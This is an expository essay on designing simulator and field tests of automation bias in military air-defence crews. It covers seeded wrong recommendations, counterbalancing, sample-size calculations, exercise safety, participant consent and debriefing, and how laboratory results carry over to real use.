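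Suppose an army wants to know whether its air-defence crews follow wrong advice from an automated aid, and whether a short deadline makes them do so more often. Each crew is two people at a simulator who decide whether to fire at each unidentified aircraft. The aid labels the aircraft and recommends firing or holding fire. The army would need about 48 crews for three days each, with one day for training and two for the test. Every crew would complete four runs of 100 aircraft, one for each combination of aid or no aid and long or short deadline.

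### Four comparable runs

A crew cannot repeat the same scenario four times, because it would remember the answers. The staff therefore write four sets of 100 aircraft that differ in headings, call signs and airfields but require the same checks. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, did this with the simulated life-support system also used in the Berlin sleep-loss experiment. They matched the faults in each block by type and complexity, so that diagnosing them took the same steps. Crews outside the test should first try all four sets unaided, to confirm that none is harder than the rest.

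The order of the runs matters too, because people improve with practice. In the Tomahawk planning study by Boussemart and colleagues, participants did better in whichever scenario came second. Hutchins and Kowalski saw signs of learning from one scenario to the next in the Navy's pilot sessions, even though each team first had about an hour's training on the equipment. They decided to train later participants to a set standard. The army should do the same, and rotate the runs so that any remaining effect of practice is spread equally across all four conditions. The letters in this table are the scenario sets.

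| Crew | First run | Second run | Third run | Fourth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No aid, long deadline (A) | Aid, long deadline (B) | No aid, short deadline (C) | Aid, short deadline (D) |
| 2 | Aid, long deadline (C) | No aid, long deadline (D) | Aid, short deadline (A) | No aid, short deadline (B) |
| 3 | No aid, short deadline (D) | Aid, short deadline (C) | No aid, long deadline (B) | Aid, long deadline (A) |
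| 4 | Aid, short deadline (B) | No aid, short deadline (A) | Aid, long deadline (D) | No aid, long deadline (C) |

Across the four crews, each condition appears once in every position and once with every set. Twelve repetitions of the pattern cover 48 crews, and a random draw decides which crew gets which order. The army also needs a few reserve crews in case data are lost. Boussemart and colleagues lost two people's data to software faults and ended up with nine participants in one order and seven in the other.

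The staff set the deadlines by timing some unaided crews. Suppose these crews need about 25 seconds to check every relevant display and about eight to check the decisive one. A 15-second deadline then puts crews under time pressure but still lets them find the contrary evidence. A 45-second deadline gives them ample time. A five-second deadline would be useless because crews could not check even the decisive display. A deadline can also create too little pressure. Rosbach and colleagues thought the way they simulated time pressure might be one reason their countdown did not make pathologists follow wrong advice more often.

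The clock starts when the aircraft and the aid's label, if there is one, appear. A new aircraft arrives every minute in all four runs, so that a shorter deadline does not also mean more aircraft per hour. The crew fills the rest of its time with a second task, such as logging radio messages. This task is essential because Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people who only monitored an automated system were very good at detecting its failures, and became complacent only when they had other work.

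As in the Navy's programme, trained staff fill the supporting posts. They pass on information at scripted times and never comment on the aid's advice. This makes the crews easier to compare, but it removes teammates who might have caught an error. An army that wants to know how often a complete crew catches errors should test complete crews and accept that the results will vary more.

### Errors that a crew could catch

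A seeded error has to be believable, and the crew must be able to discover it. The staff could model one on the loss of the Tornado in 2003 by having the aid label a friendly aircraft an anti-radiation missile and recommend that the crew fire. In the test, however, the aircraft is too slow to be such a missile, and the flight schedule lists a friendly aircraft on that route at that time. The crew can check either fact with one click. Unaided crews see the same aircraft without the label, and if they nearly always hold fire, the evidence was clear enough for a crew to make the right decision.

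Cockpit researchers have used errors of this kind. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

The staff can produce wrong advice in several ways:

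- **Scripting the aid.** A program displays recommendations that the staff wrote in advance. Every crew sees the same advice, but people who know the real aid may notice a mistake that it would never make.
- **Corrupting its inputs.** The staff withhold or alter some data, such as a weather report, and let the real aid go wrong by itself. The mistakes are realistic, but the staff must make sure that the crew can still see the correct data.
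- **Replaying its real mistakes.** The staff collect cases that the aid got wrong in earlier trials. These are the most believable, but many may be hard for people too, so the staff should keep only those that unaided crews usually get right.

A scripted aid whose errors copy real ones is probably the best choice for this test, because it lets the staff control exactly how many errors occur. If the staff instead added five errors per hundred to a real aid that was already wrong five times in a hundred, the crews would be working with an aid that was 90% reliable, not 95%.

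Some of the wrong recommendations should be to fire and others to hold fire. If all of them were to fire, a crew that dislikes firing would seem to be resisting bad advice. The staff should also include correct recommendations that look odd, so that crews don't assume every surprising recommendation is wrong. These also show whether a crew rejects good advice.

The exercise needs separate cases in which the aid fails to give an alert. In one, an aircraft leaves its route and turns towards the site the crew is defending, but the aid does not mark it. The staff record when the turn first becomes visible on the screen so that they can tell a late response from a missed one.

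Testers should measure separately the errors operators make when an aid gives wrong advice and when it gives none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015) reports an experiment in which a decision aid worked perfectly for several trials and then failed in one of these two ways. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. But when the aid gave no advice, operators still knew there was a problem to solve. An air defence aid that overlooks a turning aircraft doesn't alert the operator to the problem at all, so missing alerts could do more harm there than they did in the experiment.

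The effort of overriding the aid can also change the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra work. If crews using the real console can accept a recommendation with one button but need four steps to reject it, the simulator should work the same way. Part of the measured effect will then probably come from the controls, which the army could fix more cheaply than its crews' habits.

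### Why the errors must be rare

If the aid in service is right 95% of the time, only five of the 100 recommendations in each aided run can be wrong. More errors would give the staff more data, but the crews would stop treating the aid as they normally do. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* cites research showing that a single mistake by an automated system markedly lowers people's trust in it. When people had high expectations of the system, their trust fell more steeply than it would have after a human's mistake.

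People also tend to underestimate an aid's reliability. The students in Skitka's flight experiment guessed, on average, that the aid's instructions had been correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes the same tendency, and adds that an aid may be worse than none once its reliability falls below about 70 to 75%, so a crew would be right to reject such an aid's advice.

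If the aid were 80% reliable, as the Australian researchers suggested for future tests, a crew would see ten wrong recommendations in 50 decisions. At 95% reliability, that would take 200 decisions. An 80% setting is right for an aid that is that unreliable in use, but for a better aid it would probably make crews look more careful than they are.

Skitka's scheme is a useful model for spreading out the aid's errors. She divided missed events and wrong instructions equally among the types of event, and used twelve orders so that no error always came at the same point. The army's test would have five wrong recommendations and two missing alerts in each aided run. Having so few missing alerts makes the estimate of omission errors less precise, but adding more would reduce the crew's trust in the aid.

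### The first failure

The first wrong recommendation a crew receives differs from all later ones. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 students working without it misdiagnosed the same fault. The excess commission error was therefore about 36 percentage points, even though the experimenters had told the students to check every diagnosis.

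*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports a second experiment by the same team, which examined how one failure of the aid affects people's response to the next. All 88 students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the end of the session, and half had also received one at the start. Only two of the 44 who had seen the earlier failure accepted the final diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The paper's chi-squared test gave a p-value below 0.03, but an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.05, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

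The trust ratings fit this result. Trust fell sharply after an early failure and recovered slowly. Even after many more correct diagnoses, it never reached the level among students whose aid had been correct from the start.

Each crew can therefore supply only one observation of a first failure. Its later decisions show how it behaves once it knows from experience that the aid makes mistakes. The army needs both results and should report them separately. First-failure results matter most for an aid that is new or has worked without error for months, while later results matter most for crews who have already seen the aid fail.

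This also makes it less useful to have every crew work under both deadlines, because a crew that encounters its first error in one aided run will be warier in the next. The rotation in the table helps because crews 1 and 2 first use the aid under the long deadline and crews 3 and 4 under the short one. The army can then compare first failures in 24 crews under the long deadline with those in 24 other crews under the short one.

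Researchers disagree about when the first error should come. Parasuraman and colleagues found that after about 20 minutes, people were worse at detecting failures in an automated system of constant reliability than in one whose reliability varied. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), more people noticed a single failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. But Reichenbach and colleagues found that students who had seen five correct diagnoses before the final failure accepted the wrong diagnosis slightly more often than those who had seen 20, though the difference was not significant. According to *How Can I Trust You?*, studies also conflict on whether early or late failures damage trust more.

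The cautious choice is to let the aid be right for the first 20 aircraft and put its first error somewhere among the next 20, at a point that varies between crews. Each crew then has time to settle into normal use but cannot learn when to expect the error.

The simulator should also hide the result of each engagement until the end. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports an experiment in which 75 people did 40 memory trials with an aid and rated their trust after each one. A wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. A crew that learned it had shot down a friendly aircraft would probably distrust the aid for the rest of the day, while the trust of a crew that had rejected the same advice would change little.

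### Timing, scoring and the analysis plan

The white cell starts each critical event at a fixed point in the run, with the same number of other aircraft on the screen. It must not delay an event because a crew looks overloaded, since that would make the test easier for struggling crews. The staff who speak to the crew by radio should not know which recommendations are wrong, because a change in their tone could reveal an error.

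Software can score most decisions by comparing the log with an answer key. Human scorers need to judge only what the log does not contain, such as whether one crew member voiced a doubt and the other dismissed it. They should work from transcripts without times or references to the aid, so that they cannot tell which condition they are scoring. Two scorers should judge each transcript independently.

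The log also records which displays the crew opened, but this record can mislead. Of the 18 students in the first Berlin experiment who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They had moved through the readings as quickly as usual, whereas the students who caught the error had slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of the 11 had looked at the evidence without taking it in.

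In the second experiment, the researchers stopped each student's session as soon as the student had responded to the final diagnosis. They then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had checked and how those readings compared. Of the 11 students who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them seemed not to have fully registered what they saw. Only one appeared to have knowingly preferred the aid to the evidence.

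These numbers are very small, but the method is useful because the three groups need different remedies. People who skip checks may need more time or an easier display, while those who check but miss the conflict may need a display that makes it obvious. The questions reveal the purpose of the test, so the army can ask them only once, after the last wrong recommendation in the crew's second aided run.

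Before the first crew arrives, the staff should write down how they will analyse the results. The plan needs to settle at least the following:

- The main comparison, which here is the excess commission error under the short deadline minus that under the long one.
- What happens when a crew does not answer in time. Counting this as "hold fire" would make slow crews look as if they had resisted advice to fire.
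- When the staff may exclude a crew, for example after a simulator fault.
- How the analysis allows for similarities between decisions by the same crew and between responses to the same seeded error.

Testers often forget that their choice of wrong recommendations limits what they can conclude. If every crew met the same five, the army would learn only how crews respond to those five, however many crews took part. The four scenario sets contain 20 different wrong recommendations, which gives the army more reason to expect the same result with others.

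*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* is a checklist for medical trials in which whole groups switch treatments. Its items for researchers to report include the trial's registration number and where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan. An army may be unable to publish these, but it can still deposit a dated copy with an office outside the test team, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

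### How many crews the test needs

Suppose crews accept 10% of wrong recommendations under the long deadline and 20% under the short one. The army wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If every decision were independent of the others, it would need about 200 wrong-advice trials in each condition:

Trials per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

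But decisions by the same crew are not independent, because some crews are more trusting than others. Ten decisions by one crew therefore contain less information than one decision by each of ten crews. If each crew serves in only one condition and contributes m wrong-advice trials, the requirement becomes:

Trials per condition = 200 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same crew in the same condition. It is 0 if knowing one of a crew's decisions doesn't help predict its others, and 1 if each crew always does the same thing. With ten trials per crew and a ρ of 0.2, the army would need 200 × 2.8, or 560, trials per condition, which is 56 crews for each deadline and 112 in all.

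A crossover design, in which each crew works under both deadlines, needs far fewer. Each crew serves as its own comparison, so it matters much less that some crews are more trusting than others. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, give the formula for hospital trials, where intensive care units switch treatments halfway through. With crews in place of hospitals and decisions in place of patients, it becomes:

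Trials per condition = 200 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ − m × η]

The new term, η, is the correlation between decisions by the same crew under different deadlines. It is usually lower than ρ, because a crew changes somewhat from one run to the next. Few researchers have published values for it, but Arnup and colleagues cite suggestions to use half or four-fifths of ρ. If η is four-fifths of ρ, it is 0.16 and the requirement falls to 240 trials per condition, which 24 crews could supply. The crossover therefore needs about a fifth as many crews as separate groups would.

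| Wrong recommendations per crew at each deadline | Decisions this takes with a 95% reliable aid | Crews needed in total, separate groups | Crews needed in total, crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 400 | 168 |
| 2 | 40 | 240 | 88 |
| 5 | 100 | 144 | 40 |
| 10 | 200 | 112 | 24 |

Arnup and colleagues also include a correction for small numbers of groups, which adds two crews in either design. Ten errors per run would require the fewest crews, but each run would last more than three hours. Five errors per run is a reasonable compromise. If η were only half of ρ, however, that option would require 52 crews instead of the 40 in the table, so the army should estimate both correlations in a pilot test.

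The 40 crews would be enough to show that acceptance of wrong advice rises from 10% to 20%. To show that the deadline increases the bias itself, the army must also subtract the unaided error rates, which are uncertain too. If unaided crews make errors in 2% of these cases under both deadlines, the test needs about 230 trials in each of the four conditions, or 46 crews, which the correction raises to the planned 48. If the short deadline raises the unaided rate from 2% to 4%, the difference to detect shrinks to eight percentage points and the test needs about 76 crews. One of the easiest ways to improve the test is therefore to choose errors that unaided crews almost always catch, even in a hurry.

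The same 48 crews would face a total of 96 missing alerts under each deadline. That is enough to detect a rise in missed aircraft from 3% without the aid to about 14% with it. The rise among Skitka's students was much larger. The comparison of first failures, with 24 crews on each side, is much less sensitive. It would probably detect a rise from 10% to about 44%, but nothing much smaller.

Testing 48 crews for three days each would take 36 working days with four simulators. An event of two working weeks, about as long as a DASH, could test only 12 crews. Testing 12 crews would probably reveal a rise from 10% to a little over 30%, but could easily miss a rise to 20%.

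Arnup and colleagues cite a 2015 review of trials that used this kind of crossover. Only 10% of the sample-size calculations properly accounted for both the groups and the switching, and 34% treated every observation as independent.

A small test with a perfect result is also easy to misread. If crews reject all of 30 wrong recommendations, the true acceptance rate could still be near 10%:

Chance of no acceptances in 30 independent trials at a true rate of 10% = 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

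If crews accept none of the system's wrong advice in 30 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the acceptance rate is 9.5%. If the 30 trials came from three crews with ten each, and the correlation between trials within a crew (ρ) was 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 11 independent trials, and the limit would rise to roughly 24%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the army would need about 300 independent trials with no acceptances.

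### Moving to a live exercise

In a live exercise, a false label could lead a crew to aim a real weapon at a real aircraft. No seeded error may put anyone in danger, so every engagement must be simulated. The launchers carry no live missiles, and technicians disconnect the firing circuit instead of trusting a software setting, because confusion over Patriot's automatic mode led to the loss of an F/A-18 in 2003.

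False data must also stay inside the test. Air-defence units share their tracks, so a false label planted on one console could reach a unit that is not taking part. The staff should add the label at the crew's display, after the point where the system sends data to other units. They must never hide a collision warning or any other information that pilots or air traffic controllers use for safety. A safety officer who can see the true picture needs the authority to stop the exercise at once, with a code word that everyone knows means a real stop. Afterwards, technicians should remove the seeding software and confirm that it is gone before the equipment returns to service.

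Replaying recorded data avoids most of these dangers. The crew sits at its real console in the field, but the radar picture comes from an earlier flight and the aid's advice from a script. The staff can repeat the same event for every crew, which is impossible with live aircraft. However, recorded aircraft cannot respond, so a crew that radios a warning or asks a pilot to turn may realise that the aircraft is not there. Replay works best for decisions that a crew makes in a minute or less from what is already on the screen.

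Live aircraft are expensive, and weather and delays make it hard to keep scenarios matched, so an army could sensibly run the full test in simulators and then repeat a few of the seeded errors in the field. Five crews with two errors each would give only ten trials, which is too few to estimate a rate, but those trials could still show whether evidence one click away in the simulator is as easy to reach in a shelter with a failing radio link.

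### Deception, consent and debriefing

The test works only if crews don't know which recommendations are wrong, but the staff can be honest about almost everything else. They can tell crews that the aid will sometimes make mistakes, that some of these will be deliberate, and that the staff will explain the details afterwards. The first Berlin experiment shows that a general warning does not ruin the test, though it may make crews somewhat more careful than they would be on duty.

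The Berlin researchers did mislead the students in the second experiment about how long the session would last. They told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, but half the students stopped after one and the rest after four. This kept the students from guessing when the session would end. The researchers also hid their question about trust in the aid among 17 others about the rest of the system. Small deceptions like these do little harm if the staff explain them later.

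Consent is harder to obtain in an army than in a university because soldiers may feel unable to refuse a study when the commander asking them to join can also order them to attend the exercise. Someone outside their chain of command should ask for consent, and an ethics committee should review the plan first. Commanders should see results only for groups of crews. This confidentiality also makes the results more accurate, because a soldier who expects a mistake to affect promotion will check every recommendation more carefully than usual.

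The staff should debrief each crew before it uses the real aid again. But crews talk to one another, so an early debriefing could warn those who have yet to take part. Asking people to keep the details secret will help, and so will rotating the scenario sets, because the next crew will meet the errors in a different order and partly without the aid.

In a good debriefing, the staff go through every seeded error and show the crew the evidence that would have exposed it. They also tell the crew which errors were planted and give the aid's real record. Without that information, a crew could return to its unit convinced that a good aid is dangerous. Since trust recovers slowly after a failure, the crew should also do another run with the unaltered aid.

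Seeing an aid fail can make people check it more thoroughly. In the second Berlin experiment, students who saw the aid fail at the start went on to check 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. To find out whether its crews have also become better at checking or have just started ignoring the aid, the army should measure how often they accept correct recommendations before the first seeded error and again some weeks after the test.

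Even a modest loss of trust can be harmful. Suppose an aid is right 95 times in 100, and crews accepted 97% of its correct recommendations before the test and 85% afterwards. In every hundred decisions, they would reject about 11 more correct recommendations than before, while there would be only five wrong ones to catch.

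## What can an exercise show that a laboratory cannot, and what can neither show?

An exercise can show how a trained crew uses an automated aid when crew members hold different ranks, follow drills and have other work to do. Laboratory researchers usually remove those conditions to isolate one cause. Neither method can show how people treat an aid's advice when a mistake will kill someone, or when the aid has been right every day for a year.

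### What an exercise adds

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes external validity as the question of whether a cause has the same effect with other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. The threats to validity it lists include short artificial tasks, test conditions that differ radically from real use, and AI systems that change quickly. An exercise has longer tasks and more realistic conditions than a laboratory, but the software may change even faster because developers are often there to improve it.

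Exercises also test trained soldiers, whereas many studies of AI advice use lay people and online crowd workers, some of whom may put in little effort, as Raees and Papangelis point out. Training matters, as the French aircrew made far fewer errors after 45 minutes of practice at checking a drone's proposals.

Soldiers also have other work to do while they use an aid. Rosbach and colleagues note that research links automation bias mainly to multitasking, although it also appears in single tasks, perhaps when the machine's output is hard to verify. An air-defence operator has to fit checks of the aid's labels between radio calls, whereas someone whose only task is to judge the labels can check each one.

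Rank is harder to reproduce in a laboratory. A junior operator who doubts a label has to tell someone who outranks him, and in airline cockpits first officers sometimes stay quiet because the captain is senior to them. But a clear hierarchy could also help, because everyone knows who must report what to whom. The National Academies' *Workload Transition* suggests that the military chain of command might either help or impede the flow of information under stress. Exercise staff can record whether anyone voiced a doubt and what the senior officer did about it.

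### Does a second crew member help?

Armed forces often rely on a second person to catch the first one's mistakes. If two people each miss one wrong recommendation in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But people who know that someone else is checking may check less themselves, a tendency psychologists call social loafing.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. The participants did mental arithmetic, changed the coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to open two readings. The researchers told one group that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

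People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, compared with 85 for people who had a partner. Those with a partner checked slightly less as the session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more. Together, two partners covered 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both had kept up the solo rate of 78% and chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137.

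The experiment was too small to rule out a real advantage for pairs. The automation also never failed, so the experiment measured checking but not errors. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who had a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their teams did no better than one person. When people with a partner expected feedback on their own performance, they checked as carefully as those working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

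This may explain why working in pairs did not help the students in Skitka's flight task, although that experiment did not record how often each student checked. The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do and could not press the response buttons, so to prevent an error, that student had to notice it and persuade the pilot.

None of these pairs had trained together or had an officer in charge. Crews could do much better if they have drilled their cross-checks for months, or worse if their junior members never contradict the commander. An exercise can test this by giving the same matched scenarios to some people working alone and to others working as a crew. The log should show who checked what, so that people can receive individual feedback.

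### Officers who tested their plans on a computer

A US Army study, *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress* (Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues, 1996), suggests that people can sometimes use an aid less well when they work together. The researchers asked 56 active-duty officers to plan the next move of a division with orders to attack. The briefing had placed a powerful enemy tank army elsewhere, but the officers could discover from the information they received that it was entering the division's sector.

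Some officers worked alone and others in pairs. A random half of each group had two aids. One aid displayed intelligence about enemy units. The other let officers try a plan in a simple simulated battle and see the casualties and the movement of the front line. The researchers considered defence the right choice because the enemy was much stronger, although the Army had no approved solution for the scenario.

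| | Chose to defend, using the aids | Chose to defend, without aids |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0 of 8 | 7 of 9 |
| Individuals | 2 of 5 | 2 of 9 |

The aids gave officers a better picture of the enemy. Nine of the 13 pairs and individuals who used them found the tank army, compared with six of the 18 who worked without them. Yet all eight pairs who used the aids chose to attack, including six that had found the tank army. Many of these pairs had left some enemy units out of the simulated battle, arguing that those units would not join the defence, and the aid then predicted success.

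Leddo and colleagues suspect groupthink, the tendency of a close group to ignore uncertainty and feel invulnerable. The officers relied on a machine's output despite having evidence against it, but this is not a clear case of automation bias, because the software calculated its result from assumptions they had chosen themselves. A test that only planted wrong recommendations would miss this error. To detect it, testers have to let crews operate the aid freely and record what they enter.

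The samples are small, and the researchers left out a ninth pair that declined to use the aids and chose to defend. If that pair is included, one of the nine pairs offered the aids defended, compared with seven of the nine without them, and an exact test still gives a p-value of about 0.015. The comparison between pairs and individuals is weaker, because whether officers worked in pairs or alone depended on how many each base had scheduled for a session. The officers had no time limit, and pairs took nearly two hours on average, so the study does not show what happens under a deadline.

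Four of the nine people offered the aids did not use them, mainly because the aids were unfamiliar. An exercise lasting several days can give people enough practice to become familiar with them.

### Orders, quotas and blame

An organisation can produce rubber-stamping even if nobody in it is biased. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish between unavoidable time pressure and time pressure that commanders create. A government warned of a nuclear attack has less than 30 minutes between launch and impact, whatever its procedures. An officer reviewing a list of targets may be short of time only because a superior wants more targets.

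Their example of the latter comes from press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza. Anonymous sources told reporters that software had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of such brief reviews, so the case serves better to illustrate the mechanism than to prove it.

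Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes and a reviewer has a quota of 100 targets in a ten-hour shift. He can check 40, and has to approve or reject the other 60 without checking them. If his commander counts approvals, he will probably approve them. If the aid is wrong on 10% of its targets, about six wrong ones will then get through, even if he catches every error among the 40 he checks.

Blame can have the same effect. Amoroso and colleagues argue that an operator who overrides the system will take the blame if the override goes wrong, whereas one who follows it can blame the machine. Let p be the operator's own estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Overriding it is then the better choice for his career only if:

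p × blame for following wrong advice > (1 − p) × blame for rejecting right advice

If an operator is blamed four times as much for rejecting right advice as for approving wrong advice, the probability that the aid is wrong has to exceed 80% before rejecting its recommendation lowers the expected blame. An operator who has studied the evidence and is 70% sure that the aid is wrong will therefore still approve its recommendation.

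If an officer approves a wrong target to meet a quota, most tests would record a commission error like any other. To distinguish this from trusting the aid too much, testers can keep the aid the same and tell half the crews that the commander will count approved targets, and the other half that he will count correct decisions. They could also ask each officer in private how likely a recommendation was to be right. If officers approve targets that they privately think are wrong, the commander needs to change the quota, and more training will do little good.

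A target quota matters even if people check every target perfectly. Shereshevsky argues that the greater danger may be the number of lawful targets that software can find. Shereshevsky's example compares a human-led process that identifies 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Armed forces have often held back partly because they could not strike everything the law allowed. An experiment that gives every participant the same fixed list of targets cannot show how much more an army would attack if the list kept growing.

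### How well do results carry over from the laboratory?

The most direct way to compare the two settings is to give the same people the same task in both. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) did this with mammograms in *The "laboratory" effect*. They found that nine experienced radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another in the clinic (p < 0.01). Each radiologist had already read some of the images in their normal work, and no patient's treatment depended on the laboratory reading.

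That study did not test automated advice, so it is only a warning about laboratories in general. If officers also perform worse in a laboratory, they will make more errors both after wrong advice and without advice, so the excess commission error could be too high or too low.

Evidence about wrong advice in real use is rare because organisations seldom publish their software faults. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is an exception. Since August 2016, software has shown workers on its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. A glitch made the software read some family records as zero, so some scores were wrong.

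De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so they had evidence of their own. This result is more encouraging than those of most laboratory studies of wrong advice.

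The hotline workers may still have shown automation bias, since they could have been less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones and still followed many of the wrong ones. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and following them would have done little harm. Hotline workers also don't face the time pressure of an incoming missile.

No published study appears to have tested the same military aid, with the same seeded errors, in both a laboratory and an exercise. Taking a few errors seeded in simulator tests and repeating them in an exercise would begin to fill that gap.

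### How an exercise can mislead

Some features of exercises probably make automation bias look smaller than it is. Participants expect trickery, especially if staff have told them that some errors are deliberate, and people who are looking for errors find more of them. Exercises are also too short for crews to develop the complacency that leads them to stop checking an aid after months of correct advice.

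Being watched probably makes people more careful as well, but the evidence is fairly weak. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. An observer who seems to want fast decisions could even make the bias worse.

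Testers have good reasons to keep individual scores from commanders, but confidentiality removes the fear of blame that may lead people to approve bad recommendations on duty. In a unit that punishes overrides, the exercise would therefore understate how often people follow bad recommendations.

An exercise's script can raise or lower error rates. Everyone in an air-defence exercise knows that an attack is coming, so crews may accept a "hostile" label more readily than they would during a routine watch. That would increase commission errors that end in firing. The same expectation keeps people watching their screens, which should reduce omission errors. Adding long uneventful stretches would help, though few exercise planners want to pay for them.

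Free play, in which both sides make their own decisions, is more realistic than a script, but it prevents a direct comparison between crews. A crew that destroys most of the first raid faces a smaller second one, so careful and careless crews soon have different tasks. The measured bias could be too high or too low, and nobody could tell which. Staff can allow free play for most of the battle and still insert a few identical events for every crew.

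Changes to the tools have an equally uncertain effect. If developers fix a fault on Wednesday and crews make fewer errors on Thursday, the software may have improved or the crews may have become better at checking it. Trust also takes time to adjust, so crews may keep doubting an aid after its faults are fixed, or trust a new version with different faults. The staff should therefore freeze the software before the scored runs.

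A sponsor who wants the system to succeed will tend to make the reported bias smaller, perhaps without being dishonest. Exercise planners can choose errors that are easy to spot, invite the best crews or publish only average performance. DASH 3 compared the best tool with typical human planners, which shows how much such choices matter. An office seeking money for training against automation bias would have an incentive to make the bias look larger.

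Secrecy can distort what outsiders learn from an exercise. The Navy kept secret how often its sonar aid was wrong, which makes its fatigue experiment harder to interpret. If armed forces release reassuring results more readily than alarming ones, the published rates of automation bias will be too low.

### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | Control | Realism | Typical number of observations | Claim it can support |
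|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study | High | Low: often students and short tasks | Hundreds or thousands of decisions, often few with wrong advice | Wrong advice, or a deadline, causes errors in this task |
| Survey experiment | High | Very low: a written scenario | Hundreds or thousands of people, a few decisions each | A label or description changes what people choose on paper |
| Simulator | Fairly high | Moderate to high: trained crews and real interfaces | Dozens of crews, up to a few hundred decisions with wrong advice | Trained crews accept a certain share of known errors |
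| Live exercise | Low | High, apart from the danger | A handful of seeded errors | An error can occur with real equipment in the field |
| Accident inquiry | None | Complete | One or two events | A particular failure happened, and probably in this way |

Accident inquiries are the only source in the table that covers real combat, but they start from failures, so an inquiry into a shootdown cannot show how many times other crews rejected a similar false label. Inquiries also depend on memory, which is unreliable even in honest witnesses. The pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Recorded data can correct such mistakes, as the Aegis tapes did after the Vincennes shootdown, but they do not show what a person noticed.

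### Would combat make crews more deferential or more cautious?

Some expect people to defer to the machine more under pressure. Amoroso and colleagues argue that tight deadlines and heavy mental load favour fast, automatic thinking. The machine's target is on the screen, while the reasons to reject it may take effort to find or remember. The recommendation also anchors later judgments, keeping them close to it. Superiors who readily accept the system's advice set an example for their subordinates.

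This account is plausible, but it combines general psychology with press reports about one war. Experiments have not consistently found that short deadlines make people accept more wrong advice, and experiments on tired people have not shown that fatigue does.

Algorithm aversion is one reason to expect more caution. Shereshevsky notes that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, but he does not predict how crews will behave in combat and calls for more research on when algorithm aversion or automation bias prevails. There is also some evidence of caution in civilian life. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 systematic review that found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance, although context mattered a great deal. It also cites research on judges who ignored helpful advice about bail. The officers who used the aids in the Army planning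 study said they had accepted the output as valid, but Leddo and colleagues doubted that officers would do so as readily with lives at stake.

The weakness of evidence from courtrooms and surveys is that the people studied are not under fire. High stakes give them a reason to think longer, but in combat, thinking longer may be the most dangerous thing a crew can do.

The two sides may be describing different kinds of decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly used diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find out the truth, such as what is wrong with an engine. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly used predictions of what people will do, which nobody can get right every time. Identifying an aircraft is a diagnostic task, while estimating whether civilians will be in a building tonight is a prediction.

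An air-defence crew that thinks a missile is coming towards it risks its own life by waiting, while an officer who approves a strike from a headquarters risks other people's lives. Combat might therefore make air-defence crews quicker to accept a recommendation to fire and make officers slower to approve a planned strike. This is a guess, but an exercise could test part of it by giving the same officers both kinds of decision.

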